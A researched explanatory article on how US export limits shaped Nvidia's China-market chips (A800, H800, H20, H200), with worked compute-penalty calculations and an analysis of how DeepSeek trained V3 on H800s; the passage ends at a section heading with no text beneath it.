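# Nvidia's China-specific AI chips and the extra cost of computing under US export limits, 2022–2026

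## What the export rules measure and how a compute penalty is calculated

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these chips come from Nvidia, an American company that supplies most of the hardware on which companies build and run AI models. Nvidia responded by making special versions of its chips for the Chinese market, including the A800, the H800 and the H20. It reduced each chip's specifications to fall just inside the limit then in force. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a full-strength chip from an older generation.

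Nvidia's A100 and A800 chips belong to its Ampere generation, the H100, H800, H20 and H200 to Hopper, and the B200 and B300 to Hopper's successor, Blackwell.

A buyer who can get only weaker chips can usually still do the same computing, but it costs more because it takes more chips, cables and electricity. The compute penalty is the cost of a given amount of useful computing on the chips a buyer in China can get, divided by its cost on the best chips sold elsewhere. A penalty of 1.5 means that the buyer in China pays 50% more.

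### Arithmetic, memory and the links between chips

An AI model is mainly a long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the model on a large body of data and correcting it. Inference uses the finished model to produce answers. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and their speed depends on three properties of the chip.

Arithmetic speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, and it varies with the number format. FP16, FP8 and FP4 store each number in 16, 8 and 4 bits respectively, and fewer bits allow faster but less precise arithmetic. The H100, the baseline for most comparisons, performs 989.5 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8.

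Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip reads its memory. Leading AI chips keep the model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory in the same package as the processor. An H100 reads about 3.4 terabytes (trillion bytes) a second.

Interconnect bandwidth is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's link is called NVLink, and on the H100 it carries 900 gigabytes a second, counting both directions.

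Training depends mostly on arithmetic. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, explains that the whole dataset is available at the start, so engineers can split it into large batches and spread them over many chips. Each chip uses a weight for many multiplications after reading it from memory, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. Training also sends heavy traffic over the interconnect, because the chips are all training the same model and must pool their corrections to the weights after each batch, and because a large model does not fit on one chip. It is less clear how much a slow interconnect slows training. Industry experts told IFP that engineers can generally arrange training to avoid network bottlenecks, though some penalty may appear on clusters of well over 100,000 chips.

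Generating text depends more on memory speed than training does. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the chip must read the weights again, along with stored intermediate results from the text so far. If a model has 70 billion 8-bit weights (70 gigabytes), an H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read them once, which limits a single user to fewer than 50 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.07 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units are idle for the rest of the time while the chip reads memory. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users with each reading of the weights, but requests arrive unpredictably and users want quick answers, so the batches stay much smaller than in training.

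Besides memory, inference depends on arithmetic and sometimes on the links between chips. The model processes the user's whole question at once before it writes anything, and that stage depends on arithmetic much as training does. Very large models that must answer quickly also need fast links, because operators split them across many chips. Any statement about a chip's penalty must therefore specify the workload.

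### Total processing performance and performance density

US officials use a measure called total processing performance (TPP) to compare arithmetic speed across number formats. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and administers export controls, gives the formula in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

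MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C), the basic step in multiplying tables of numbers. The formula doubles MacTOPS because data sheets conventionally count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so the result is the operations-per-second figure that the manufacturer prints. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication, so multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one counts as 8-bit.

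For the H100 in FP16, the printed figure of 989.5 corresponds to 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates a second, and 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. In FP8, 1,979 × 8 is also 15,832. The results match because halving the bits exactly doubles the speed. If a chip's formats give different results, the highest one counts. Exporters must use the speed for dense calculations. Nvidia also advertises figures twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which at least two of every four numbers are zero and the chip can skip the zeros, but those figures don't count toward TPP.

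The formula is less useful for comparing chips from different generations. A B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, so its TPP is 1.5 times what its FP8 speed alone would give. A developer who trains in FP8 gets no benefit from the higher figure. IFP warns that TPP can be misleading for this reason. In December 2025 it knew of no flagship model trained in FP4, so it made most of its comparisons in FP8.

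Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Only logic silicon with non-planar transistors, which practically all advanced processors use, counts towards the area, so the memory stacks are excluded. The H100's processor measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.4. BIS introduced the measure in 2023 to stop buyers from getting round a TPP limit by using more, smaller chips. If Nvidia cut the H100 design into four equal parts and sold them separately, each would have a TPP of only 3,958 but the same density of 19.4.

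The export rules have measured different things over time. The 2022 rule combined arithmetic speed with interconnect bandwidth, and the 2023 rule replaced interconnect bandwidth with performance density. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added memory bandwidth to the test for licence applications. A company designing a chip to fall just under the thresholds can leave at full strength whatever the current rule does not measure.

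A chip over the limit can still be sold if BIS grants the exporter a licence. BIS normally refuses applications that fall under a presumption of denial, while those under case-by-case review are judged on their merits and may still be refused. The January 2026 rule moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for direct exports from the United States to China, provided the exporter meets a list of conditions. Shipments to China from third countries stayed under the presumption of denial. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

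### From one chip to a whole cluster

Performance per chip is the simplest way to compare two chips, and it tends to produce the largest gaps. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares the B300 with the H20, the best chip Nvidia could export to China under the rules of early 2025. The B300 has 23.6 times the H20's TPP, but it also costs several times as much, so it has 5.16 times the TPP per dollar. Both ratios use the B300's FP4 speed. In FP8, the ratio per dollar is about 3.4.

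The per-chip figure is the number of restricted chips needed to replace one unrestricted chip. It equals the compute penalty only if the two chips cost the same. IFP argues that per-chip comparisons have little strategic relevance where both kinds of chip can be networked in similar ways, because a buyer can make up the difference by buying more chips. That seems right for most training, but less so for inference on very large models, where the number of chips joined by fast links affects performance.

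Per-dollar figures depend on price data that is often missing or unreliable. Nvidia does not usually publish retail prices for its top chips, and large customers negotiate. Del Sozzo and colleagues excluded roughly a third of the chips in their dataset from the per-dollar analysis for lack of reliable prices. Their performance figures are also theoretical peaks, which a chip can sustain only briefly before it overheats and slows down.

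A buyer who needs twice as many chips also needs more switches, cables and power, and a comparison per cluster tries to count these. IFP's method starts from a reference cluster of B300s and asks what it would cost to reach the same total arithmetic speed with another chip. From data on 41 clusters that developers had used to train leading models, which the research group Epoch AI compiled, IFP takes it that servers make up 71% of the reference cluster's cost, the network between servers 19% and energy 10%. It then makes some simplifying assumptions:

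- Every cluster consists of servers with eight chips each.
- The ratio between the prices of two servers is the same as the ratio between their rental prices in the cloud.
- Networking hardware costs the same per chip whichever chip it connects, and the total rises in proportion to the number of chips, with a jump whenever the network needs another layer of switches.

Leaving out those jumps, the method reduces to one line:

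Penalty = n × (0.71 × p + 0.19 + 0.10 × e)

Here n is the number of restricted servers that match one reference server, p is the price of a restricted server as a fraction of the reference server's price, and e is the same fraction for power. With IFP's figures for the H200, the formula gives 1.45, or an extra cost of 45%, close to the figure of around 50% that IFP reports.

An invented case shows how the levels relate. A company outside China builds a training cluster from Chip A for $100 million. The best chip that a Chinese competitor can buy is Chip B, which has half the arithmetic speed of Chip A and the same memory bandwidth. A server of Chip B costs 70% as much as a server of Chip A and draws 80% of the power. Per chip, the ratio is 2. Per dollar it is 2 × 0.7, or 1.4. For the cluster, the Chinese company needs twice as many servers:

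| Cost item | Cluster of Chip A | Equally fast cluster of Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $71 million | 2 × 0.7 × 71 = $99.4 million |
| Networking | $19 million | 2 × 19 = $38 million |
| Energy | $10 million | 2 × 0.8 × 10 = $16 million |
| Total | $100 million | $153.4 million |

The compute penalty for training is 1.53. It is higher than the per-dollar figure because connecting a slow chip costs as much as connecting a fast one.

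Suppose that Chip B also has a slower link, and that its arithmetic units sit idle for a tenth of the training run while they wait for data from other chips. The cluster then delivers 90% of the useful computing for the same money, so the penalty rises to 1.53 ÷ 0.9, or 1.70, even though Chip B's TPP and price have not changed. A comparison of arithmetic speeds would miss this extra cost. No data sheet lists the idle time, which depends on the model and on how well the engineers have organised the work.

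For generating text the same chip looks quite different. Memory bandwidth sets the pace, Chip B has as much of it as Chip A, and one server replaces one server. With n = 1 the formula gives 0.77. The Chinese company would pay less than its foreign competitor, since it gets a discount for missing arithmetic that it hardly needs. (This supposes that the link is fast enough for the model in question.)

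These calculations are rough. IFP describes its results as high-level estimates, and the method does not account for cheaper electricity in China, subsidies, or what Chinese buyers pay middlemen.

### Time, other sources and quantity

A compute penalty is specific to the date it is calculated for, because the restricted chip stays the same while the chips it is compared with improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the FP16 speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years, and that FP16 speed per dollar has grown by about 41% a year. At that rate, Chip B's per-dollar penalty of 1.4 would rise to nearly 2 after one year and about 2.8 after two, if its price did not change. Epoch AI, which counted a wider range of chips, put the growth per dollar at 30% a year, which would make the penalty about 2.4 after two years. Memory bandwidth has improved much more slowly, doubling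 every 3.3 to 3.4 years. A chip that Nvidia has weakened only in arithmetic should therefore fall behind more slowly at generating text than at training.

Buyers in China also have alternatives to the chips Nvidia designs for the Chinese market. Chinese companies such as Huawei make AI chips, smugglers bring in banned ones, and a Chinese company that could not legally buy a top Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. The cheapest of these sources caps the penalty. If renting Chip A in another country costs 20% more than owning it, a company that can rent all the capacity it needs faces a penalty of 1.2 for training, however poor value Chip B is. Policy can change the cap. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule against using foreign data centres to evade the chip limits. The rule also requires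 new licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. If enforcement cuts off rentals, the penalty rises even if the chips on sale in China stay the same.

The ratio also does not measure how many chips a buyer can get. At a penalty of 1.5, China would be in a very different position with a million chips than with ten thousand. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of January 2026 limits quantity directly by requiring an exporter to show that the total processing performance it sends to China in a given product will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers in the same product. Domestic production could do little to fill a gap, since IFP estimated that China's output of AI chips would reach only 1% to 2% of American production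 in 2026. When chips are that scarce, the list price is a poor guide to what the next one costs, and the formula cannot be used for a buyer who cannot get any, because there is no price to enter.

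## The A800: a slower link between chips, 2022

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China. Converge Digest reported that the restriction also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip speed. In October the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued a general rule that combined the same two criteria and set an exact threshold for each.

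### The two-part test

The rule restricted a chip only if it met both of these conditions:

- Its total data rate to and from other chips, counting both directions and every input and output, was 600 gigabytes a second or more. Traffic with the chip's own working memory did not count.
- Its arithmetic speed, on the measure that BIS later named total processing performance (TPP), was 4,800 or more.

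BIS gave the example of a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which is exactly at the second limit. Nvidia's data sheet lists the A100 at 312 trillion in FP16 without sparsity, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, about 4% over that limit. The A100's NVLink speed of 600 gigabytes a second reached the other limit. The chip therefore needed a licence, and BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial.

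Nvidia had to bring only one of the two figures under its limit, so it reduced NVLink's speed to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result as the A800. According to *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a product guide from the server maker Lenovo, link speed is the only difference between the A800 and the A100.

| Specification (80 GB server-board version) | A100 | A800 | October 2022 limit |
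|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed, trillion operations a second | 312 | 312 | 300 |
| TPP | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,800 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second | 2,039 | 2,039 | none |
| NVLink bandwidth, gigabytes a second | 600 | 400 | 600, including other connections |

Nvidia slowed the A800's link more than the export limit required. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the A100's NVLink consists of 12 links of 50 gigabytes a second each. Both chips also have a PCIe connection, the standard link to the rest of the server, which adds 64 gigabytes a second. The A800's total is 464 gigabytes a second, but with ten NVLink links it would have been 564, still under the limit.

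Nvidia could also have complied with the rule by keeping the link at full speed and slowing the arithmetic by about 4%. The rule therefore didn't have to reduce an A100-class chip's performance by more than about 4% on any workload.

Nvidia confirmed the A800 in November 2022, after Reuters found Chinese server makers advertising it. *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022) reported that the company called it an alternative to the A100 for customers in China and said it met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The limit on programming mattered because the rule also covered chips that users could reprogram to reach the restricted speed. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to offer the chip, as it had warned that the limits could affect about $400 million of sales to China in the quarter ending that October.

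The chip went into production in the third quarter, which ended in late October at the latest, if Nvidia meant its own financial year. Nvidia must have started the design before BIS published the rule, and it already knew from the August restriction which two properties would count.

### When a slower link delays training

Developers divide a training run among chips in several ways at once. Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Hiding Communication Cost in Distributed LLM Training via Micro-batch Co-execution*, describe three that matter here:

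- In data parallelism, groups of chips hold complete copies of the model and work on different data. They pool their corrections to the weights once per batch.
- In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers of the model, and each passes its results to the next.
- In tensor parallelism, several chips share the work of a single layer. They have to combine their partial results in every layer before the next calculation can start.

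Tensor parallelism produces far more traffic than the other two, so developers usually keep it inside one server, where NVLink joins the chips. The A800's reduced NVLink speed slows this traffic. Servers exchange data over a separate, much slower network, which Nvidia did not change. *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism*, a 2021 paper on training large language models, puts a typical network connection at 50 gigabytes a second per A100. The A800's NVLink is still eight times as fast.

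A slower link adds almost no time to a job if the chip has other work to do while the data travels. According to the same paper, an A100 needs to perform about 484 operations for every byte it exchanges over NVLink, or the link becomes the bottleneck. At the A800's link speed, the figure rises by half, to about 726. If a job does more arithmetic per byte than that, and the arithmetic doesn't depend on the data in transit, the slower link doesn't delay it.

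In tensor parallelism the next calculation often does depend on the data in transit, so the chip waits. Suppose an A100 spends a share w of the training run waiting for NVLink. At two-thirds of the speed each wait lasts 1.5 times as long, so:

A800 training time ÷ A100 training time = 1 + 0.5 × w

A job that spends a tenth of its time waiting on A100s would take 5% longer on A800s. (The formula leaves out transfers that an A100 hides completely behind calculation and an A800 does not.)

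Wang and colleagues measured how long 64 A800s in eight servers waited for data from one another. When they trained a Llama model with 66 billion weights, tensor-parallel exchanges took about 10% of the total time. A100s would have completed those exchanges in two-thirds of the time, so the A800 was roughly 3.4% slower on this job. That is close to the slowdown buyers would have seen if Nvidia had slightly reduced the chip's arithmetic speed instead.

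The same cluster reached 186 trillion operations a second per chip, or 60% of the theoretical peak. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) puts Meta's training of a similar-sized model on 2,048 A100s at 49% of peak. Meta's cluster was 32 times as large, which makes it harder to keep every chip busy, so the higher percentage doesn't make the A800 the better chip. But these numbers suggest that the slower link was not a severe handicap.

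Two other experiments suggest losses of a similar size. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026) recorded training runs on A100s and replayed them in a simulator with better connections. In the two largest jobs, on 128 and 256 chips, doubling the interconnect resources shortened each training step by only 3.9% and 3.4%, because arithmetic was the bottleneck. If waiting time is inversely proportional to link speed, cutting the speed by a third adds as much time as doubling it saves, so an A800 would lose no more than about 4% on these jobs. Smaller jobs gained much more, up to 28.7% from a faster network between servers and up to 53.9% from joining more chips with fast links, but the A800 changed neither the network nor the number of chips joined.

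The other experiment tested software that lets chips exchange data while they calculate. *FLUX* (2024) reports that the software sped up training by at most 4% to 5% on 128 A100s connected by NVLink. On A100s connected only by PCIe, which is roughly a tenth as fast, it sped up training by as much as 24% to 37%, depending on the software used for comparison. A link evidently has to be much slower than the A800's before it becomes the main limit on training speed.

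Better software can also recover some of the loss. Wang and colleagues had each chip process two small batches at once, calculating for one while exchanging data for the other. This raised the A800s' training speed by 7% to 24%. Part of the gain came from overlapping calculation with traffic between servers, which A100s would also have had to handle. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, later used its own methods to work around slow links on the H800.

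The A800 and the A100 are equivalent for inference on a single chip, since their memory is equally fast and nothing crosses NVLink. The evidence is less clear for models split across eight chips. In the *FLUX* tests, overlapping the traffic between A100s with computation sped up prompt processing by up to 14% against one software baseline and up to 45% against another. Some of that gain may reflect inefficient baselines, but the A800 could still lose more speed here than in training. However, in at least one inference test by Ding and colleagues, the benefit of doubling NVLink's speed works out to under 0.5%.

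### The claim that the A800 runs at 70% of an A100

Press reports gave a much larger loss of speed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Chinese A800 GPU's Performance Revealed* put the A800 at 70% of the A100's speed, citing MyDrivers, a Chinese technology site. TweakTown's *Performance for NVIDIA's cutdown A800 GPU for the Chinese market revealed* then repeated the figure. Neither article described a test or named a workload. Tom's Hardware printed a table of the A100's published arithmetic speeds reduced by about 30%, with question marks beside many of the reduced figures.

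Nvidia's data sheet for a workstation version of the A800 contradicts that table. It lists a peak of 623.8 trillion operations a second with sparsity, compared with 437 in Tom's Hardware and 624 for the A100. A 30% cut in arithmetic speed also makes little sense under the export rule, because it would have brought the TPP down to about 3,500, and Nvidia could then have left the link at full speed.

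If the 70% figure described training speed instead, the A800 would take 1.43 times as long as the A100 to train a model. By the formula above, an A100 would then have to spend 86% of its time waiting for NVLink, which doesn't happen in any sensible training run. MyDrivers may have meant the speed of the link, since the A800's 400 GB/s is 67% of the A100's 600 GB/s, but that is a guess.

In a more careful criticism, Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, told Reuters that the slower link was a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together. But he was judging from the specifications, and NVLink on these chips works within a server. Most of the connections in a cluster of thousands run over the network between servers, which the A800 did not change.

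### Prices and scarcity

In the summer of 2023, the price of an A800 in China rose from about CNY 90,000 ($12,400) to nearly CNY 110,000 ($15,000) in two weeks. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's A800 Compute GPU Price Jumps 20% on Export Fears*, citing the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes, attributes the increase to rumours of a new US ban. The chip had not changed, so the whole increase came from scarcity and fear of further scarcity.

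The A800's price is harder to compare with the A100's, because Nvidia could no longer freely sell the A100 in China and prices elsewhere were negotiated. The table below shows results for two assumed A100 prices outside China. The calculations use IFP's cost shares from the previous section, a 3% performance loss, and the assumption that server prices rise in proportion to chip prices.

| Assumed A100 price outside China | Compute penalty before the rise | Compute penalty after the rise |
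|---|---|---|
| $12,400, the same as the A800 before the rise | 1.03 | 1.18 |
| $10,000 | 1.21 | 1.40 |

If the two chips originally cost the same, the A800's design accounts for 3 percentage points of the later penalty and scarcity for the other 15. If the A100 was cheaper, scarcity accounts for more. These results are probably somewhat high, because a server contains other parts whose prices should not have jumped. The reported prices are also for the PCIe card, which can connect through NVLink to only one other card, while large training clusters normally use the server-board version.

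Some buyers could not get enough chips. Tom's Hardware reported that the A800 had sold out in China and that Chinese companies were renting computing power from providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, often in Singapore. Sun Jin of CloudWalk, a Chinese AI company, said that renting cost 50% to 100% more than building a data centre. This implies a penalty of about 1.5 to 2 for companies that had to rent, far more than the slower link could cause. But US export limits did not cause all of the shortage, because demand for AI chips was surging everywhere. A price rise that affects all buyers equally doesn't increase the penalty.

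The H100, which followed the A100, has 3.2 times the A800's TPP. Once it was on sale abroad, a buyer in China who could get only A800s was behind by much more than the 3% in the A100 comparison.

### The response in Washington

The Commerce Department declined to comment on the A800 when Reuters asked in November 2022, and Nvidia would not say whether it had consulted the department. Alexander Harrowell, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, was not surprised by the chip. He said in AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* that vendors were trying to find out which restrictions limited them most.

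Reports emerged in the spring of 2023 that the White House was considering tighter limits. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the new rule, issued in October, would "further shut off pathways to evade our restrictions" (RCR Wireless, 2023). The rule dropped the bandwidth test, which ended the A800's exemption, and Lenovo withdrew the chip from sale that month.

Raimondo was blunter in December 2023. If a company redesigned a chip around a particular "cut line" in a way that let China do AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day", according to TechSpot's *US government warns Nvidia against circumventing China export restriction by redesigning chips*. The government had taken about eleven months to control the A800. Fox Business' *Commerce secretary to crack down on Nvidia AI chips* reported that she acknowledged chip executives had been "a little cranky" with her over lost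 revenue.

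## The H800 and what DeepSeek did with it, 2023–2025

Nvidia adapted the H100 for China much as it had adapted the A100. It slowed the link between chips, kept the arithmetic that AI uses at full speed, and sold the result in China as the H800 until the October 2023 rule banned it.

The H800 is the best documented of Nvidia's China chips because DeepSeek trained a leading model, DeepSeek-V3, on 2,048 of them and published its methods. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, a version that reasons through problems step by step, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a day. People then argued about whether US export controls had worked.

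### What Nvidia cut and what it left

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, lists two reductions in the server version of the H800. NVLink carries 400 gigabytes a second instead of the H100's 900, and 64-bit arithmetic is slower. The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* puts the 64-bit cap at 1 trillion operations a second and describes the chip as otherwise the same as an 80 GB H100.

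The 64-bit cap has almost no effect on AI developers, because AI mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Scientific simulations do need 64-bit precision, but Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 64-bit units had become a lower priority in Nvidia's data-centre chips generally. The slower link was enough for the H800 to pass the October 2022 test. Without it, the chip would have needed a licence, because its TPP was more than three times the limit.

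| Specification (server version) | A800 | H800 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed, trillion operations a second | 312 | 989.5 | 989.5 |
| TPP | 4,992 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second | 2,039 | 3,350 | 3,350 |
| NVLink bandwidth, gigabytes a second | 400 | 400 | 900 |

Reports give several speeds for the H800's NVLink connection. The 400 gigabytes a second often cited counts both directions, so the link carries 200 each way, of which Zhao and colleagues could use about 160. The H100's PCIe card, a separate product, has a NVLink speed of 600 gigabytes a second, so reports that use it as the baseline show a smaller cut. The Next Platform notes that the H800's PCIe card also has fewer working cores and slower memory, at 2 terabytes a second, but the H100's PCIe card has the same limitations, so they are not a result of export rules.

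The H800 calculates 3.2 times as fast as the A800, but its link is no faster. To avoid idling, it has to do about three times as much calculation as the A800 for every byte it exchanges, so the slow link is a bigger handicap.

The method from the previous section gives a rough size for the handicap. If an H100 spends a share w of a training run waiting for NVLink, each wait lasts 900 ÷ 400 = 2.25 times as long on an H800, so:

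H800 training time ÷ H100 training time = 1 + 1.25 × w

The ratio can't exceed 2.25, and it would only reach that for a job that consisted entirely of waiting. A more realistic case is the model with 66 billion weights that Wang and colleagues trained on A800s, where tensor-parallel exchanges took about 10% of the time. On H800s those exchanges would take just as long, but the chips could do the rest of the work up to 3.2 times as fast, so the exchanges would grow to about 26% of the total. H100s would finish the exchanges in less than half the time. The whole job would therefore take about 17% longer on H800s than on H100s, compared with roughly 3.4% longer on A800s than on A100s.

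At equal prices, that is a compute penalty of 1.17. This figure is probably too high because some of the remaining work was traffic between servers, which a faster chip does not speed up.

### Why DeepSeek-V3 produces so much traffic

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and the model picks eight of them for each token. These layers also have one more expert that processes every token. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights to process each token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token.

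This saving required extra traffic between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so a token's data usually had to travel to other servers and back in every such layer. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), moving the data took about as long as the calculation, so chips that waited for each transfer would have been idle for about half of the combined time.

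Most of the delay came from the network between servers, which carries 50 gigabytes a second per chip. Nvidia had not slowed this network to meet the export limit. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek fitted eight fast network cards per server to make up for the slower NVLink. But Nvidia's standard H100 server also has eight, so a foreign competitor with H100s would have faced much the same network bottleneck.

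### How DeepSeek reduced and hid the traffic

DeepSeek cut the traffic between servers with what it calls node-limited routing (a node is a server). Without a limit, a token's eight experts could be in eight different servers, and its data would cross the network eight times. DeepSeek allowed at most four servers per token. The model scores each server by how well its two best-matching experts suit the token, then chooses the eight experts from the four highest-scoring servers. The data crosses the network once per server, and NVLink passes it to the right chips inside.

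This halves the network traffic in the worst case, but a token can't always reach the experts that suit it best. Zhao and colleagues say they tested such techniques for accuracy loss on smaller models before using them in the main run.

DeepSeek's figures also suggest that the slower NVLink did not delay this traffic. At 160 gigabytes a second, NVLink is 3.2 times as fast as the network, so it can pass on 3.2 copies of a token's data in the time the network takes to deliver one to a server. It needs to pass on only two, because the token's eight experts are spread across four servers. NVLink was therefore busy for roughly 63% as long as the network. An H100's NVLink would have spent more time idle without delivering the data any sooner.

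DeepSeek used a scheduling method called DualPipe to run most of the remaining data transfers during calculation. Training involves a forward pass, which runs data through the model, and a backward pass, which calculates corrections to the weights. Like the software that Wang and colleagues tested on A800s, DualPipe has each chip work on two small batches at once. It pairs the forward pass of one with the backward pass of the other. DeepSeek reports that all the transfers within each pair took place during calculation. Since the transfers would otherwise have taken about as long as the calculation, the method nearly halves the time for that part of the work.

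Zhao and colleagues found that the paired passes took about 14 seconds of each 19.9-second training step. Chips were idle for another 2 seconds because a pipeline needs time to fill and empty. DualPipe also uses more memory because each chip must keep two copies of its share of the weights. DeepSeek says this mattered little because it had divided the experts among so many chips.

The H800's slower NVLink forced DeepSeek to give up tensor parallelism in training, which would have reduced memory use. To save memory without it, DeepSeek recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them, stored others in 8 bits, and moved a running average of the weights to the servers' ordinary memory. DeepSeek describes the extra work as minor.

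### The processor units set aside for communication

DeepSeek also reserved 20 of the 132 processor units on each H800 for communication. These units forwarded data between the network and NVLink, combined the results from the experts, and converted number formats. DeepSeek wrote some of the instructions in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips, so that the transfers would interfere less with the calculation.

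Twenty units were enough to run both the network and NVLink at full speed, but their matrix-multiplying hardware went unused. That left 112 of the chip's 132 units for the model. If speed depended only on arithmetic, the work would take 132 ÷ 112 = 1.18 times as long as on a chip that could use every unit.

The penalty compared with an H100 must be lower, because an H100 cluster running the same software would also have to reserve units for traffic between servers. This figure also should not be added to the 17% estimated above, which was for a developer who used tensor parallelism and accepted the waiting. In both calculations, the H800's training penalty is a factor of less than about 1.2, if an H800 cost the same as an H100.

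Overall, DeepSeek's chips each reached 432 trillion operations a second, or 43.7% of their 16-bit peak. Wang and colleagues reached 60% on A800s, but with a model that uses all its weights for every token and requires much less data transfer between servers. DeepSeek also did most of its arithmetic in FP8, which has twice the peak speed, so 43.7% overstates how well it used the hardware. These percentages don't isolate the effect of the slower link; measuring that would require repeating the run on H100s.

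### Inference on the H800

The H800's memory is as fast as the H100's, so the two chips generate text equally fast when a model fits on one chip. DeepSeek-V3 doesn't fit on one chip, and the minimum setup DeepSeek described for generating text with it has 320 chips in 40 servers. The chips send data directly to each other over the network.

Zhao and colleagues calculated the maximum speed of this kind of system. Sending a batch of 32 tokens to the experts and collecting the results takes about 121 microseconds per layer. That doubles to 242 because the chips alternate between two batches. At that rate, 61 layers take 14.76 milliseconds, so a user would get at most 67 tokens a second. The 50-gigabyte-per-second network sets this limit, so H100s in the same arrangement would be no faster.

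Newer hardware could be far faster in theory. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a Blackwell system, joins 72 chips with links of 900 gigabytes a second each way, and the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 1,200 tokens a second for one user. Zhao and colleagues did not test this ceiling, and it is not a comparison of cost. But it suggests that buyers limited to H800s would fall much further behind when Blackwell arrived than they had against the H100, at least for large models that must answer quickly.

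### The $5.576 million training bill

The figure that made DeepSeek famous is a simple multiplication of chip hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final tuning (post-training) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
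| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's reported 2.664 million chip hours are plausible. At 250 billion operations per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Each chip would have to average about 386 trillion operations a second, or 39% of the H800's 16-bit peak. (The 43.7% figure includes some operations that the model can skip.) DeepSeek also reports processing 272.8 billion tokens a day, which implies 54 days of training, or 2.67 million chip hours. All these inputs come from DeepSeek, so they can't prove that the run happened as described, but it would not have required more chips than DeepSeek reported or unusual speed.

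The price is less certain. The Next Platform did not know whether $2 an hour was the going rate in China. At $3 an hour, the same run would have cost $8.4 million.

DeepSeek stated that the total excluded earlier research and experiments. Gregory Allen (2025) put the number of those experiments in the hundreds in *DeepSeek*, his testimony to the House Science Committee. Allen then directed an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He also said that the total left out post-training, which is not quite right, since it includes 5,000 hours of post-training. The total does leave out the computing that DeepSeek needs to serve users.

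The $6 million figure also excludes staff and the cost of owning a large stock of chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, say that quoting it is like giving one part of a product's bill of materials as the whole cost. They estimate that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. The company had about 150 employees and reportedly offered some candidates more than $1.3 million. A team spent several months developing one of its main inventions, a way to reduce the memory that a conversation takes up.

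The SemiAnalysis estimates rely on anonymous industry sources and cover chips that DeepSeek shared with its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which used some of them for trading. Even so, $5.576 million is clearly a small part of the cost of developing the model.

It is also of little use for estimating the compute penalty. An American company would also have had to pay for experiments and staff, and it could have used DeepSeek's efficient model design on H100s. The penalty depends on what the same run would have cost on H100s, and the total would have been small on either chip.

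### What DeepSeek shows about the export controls

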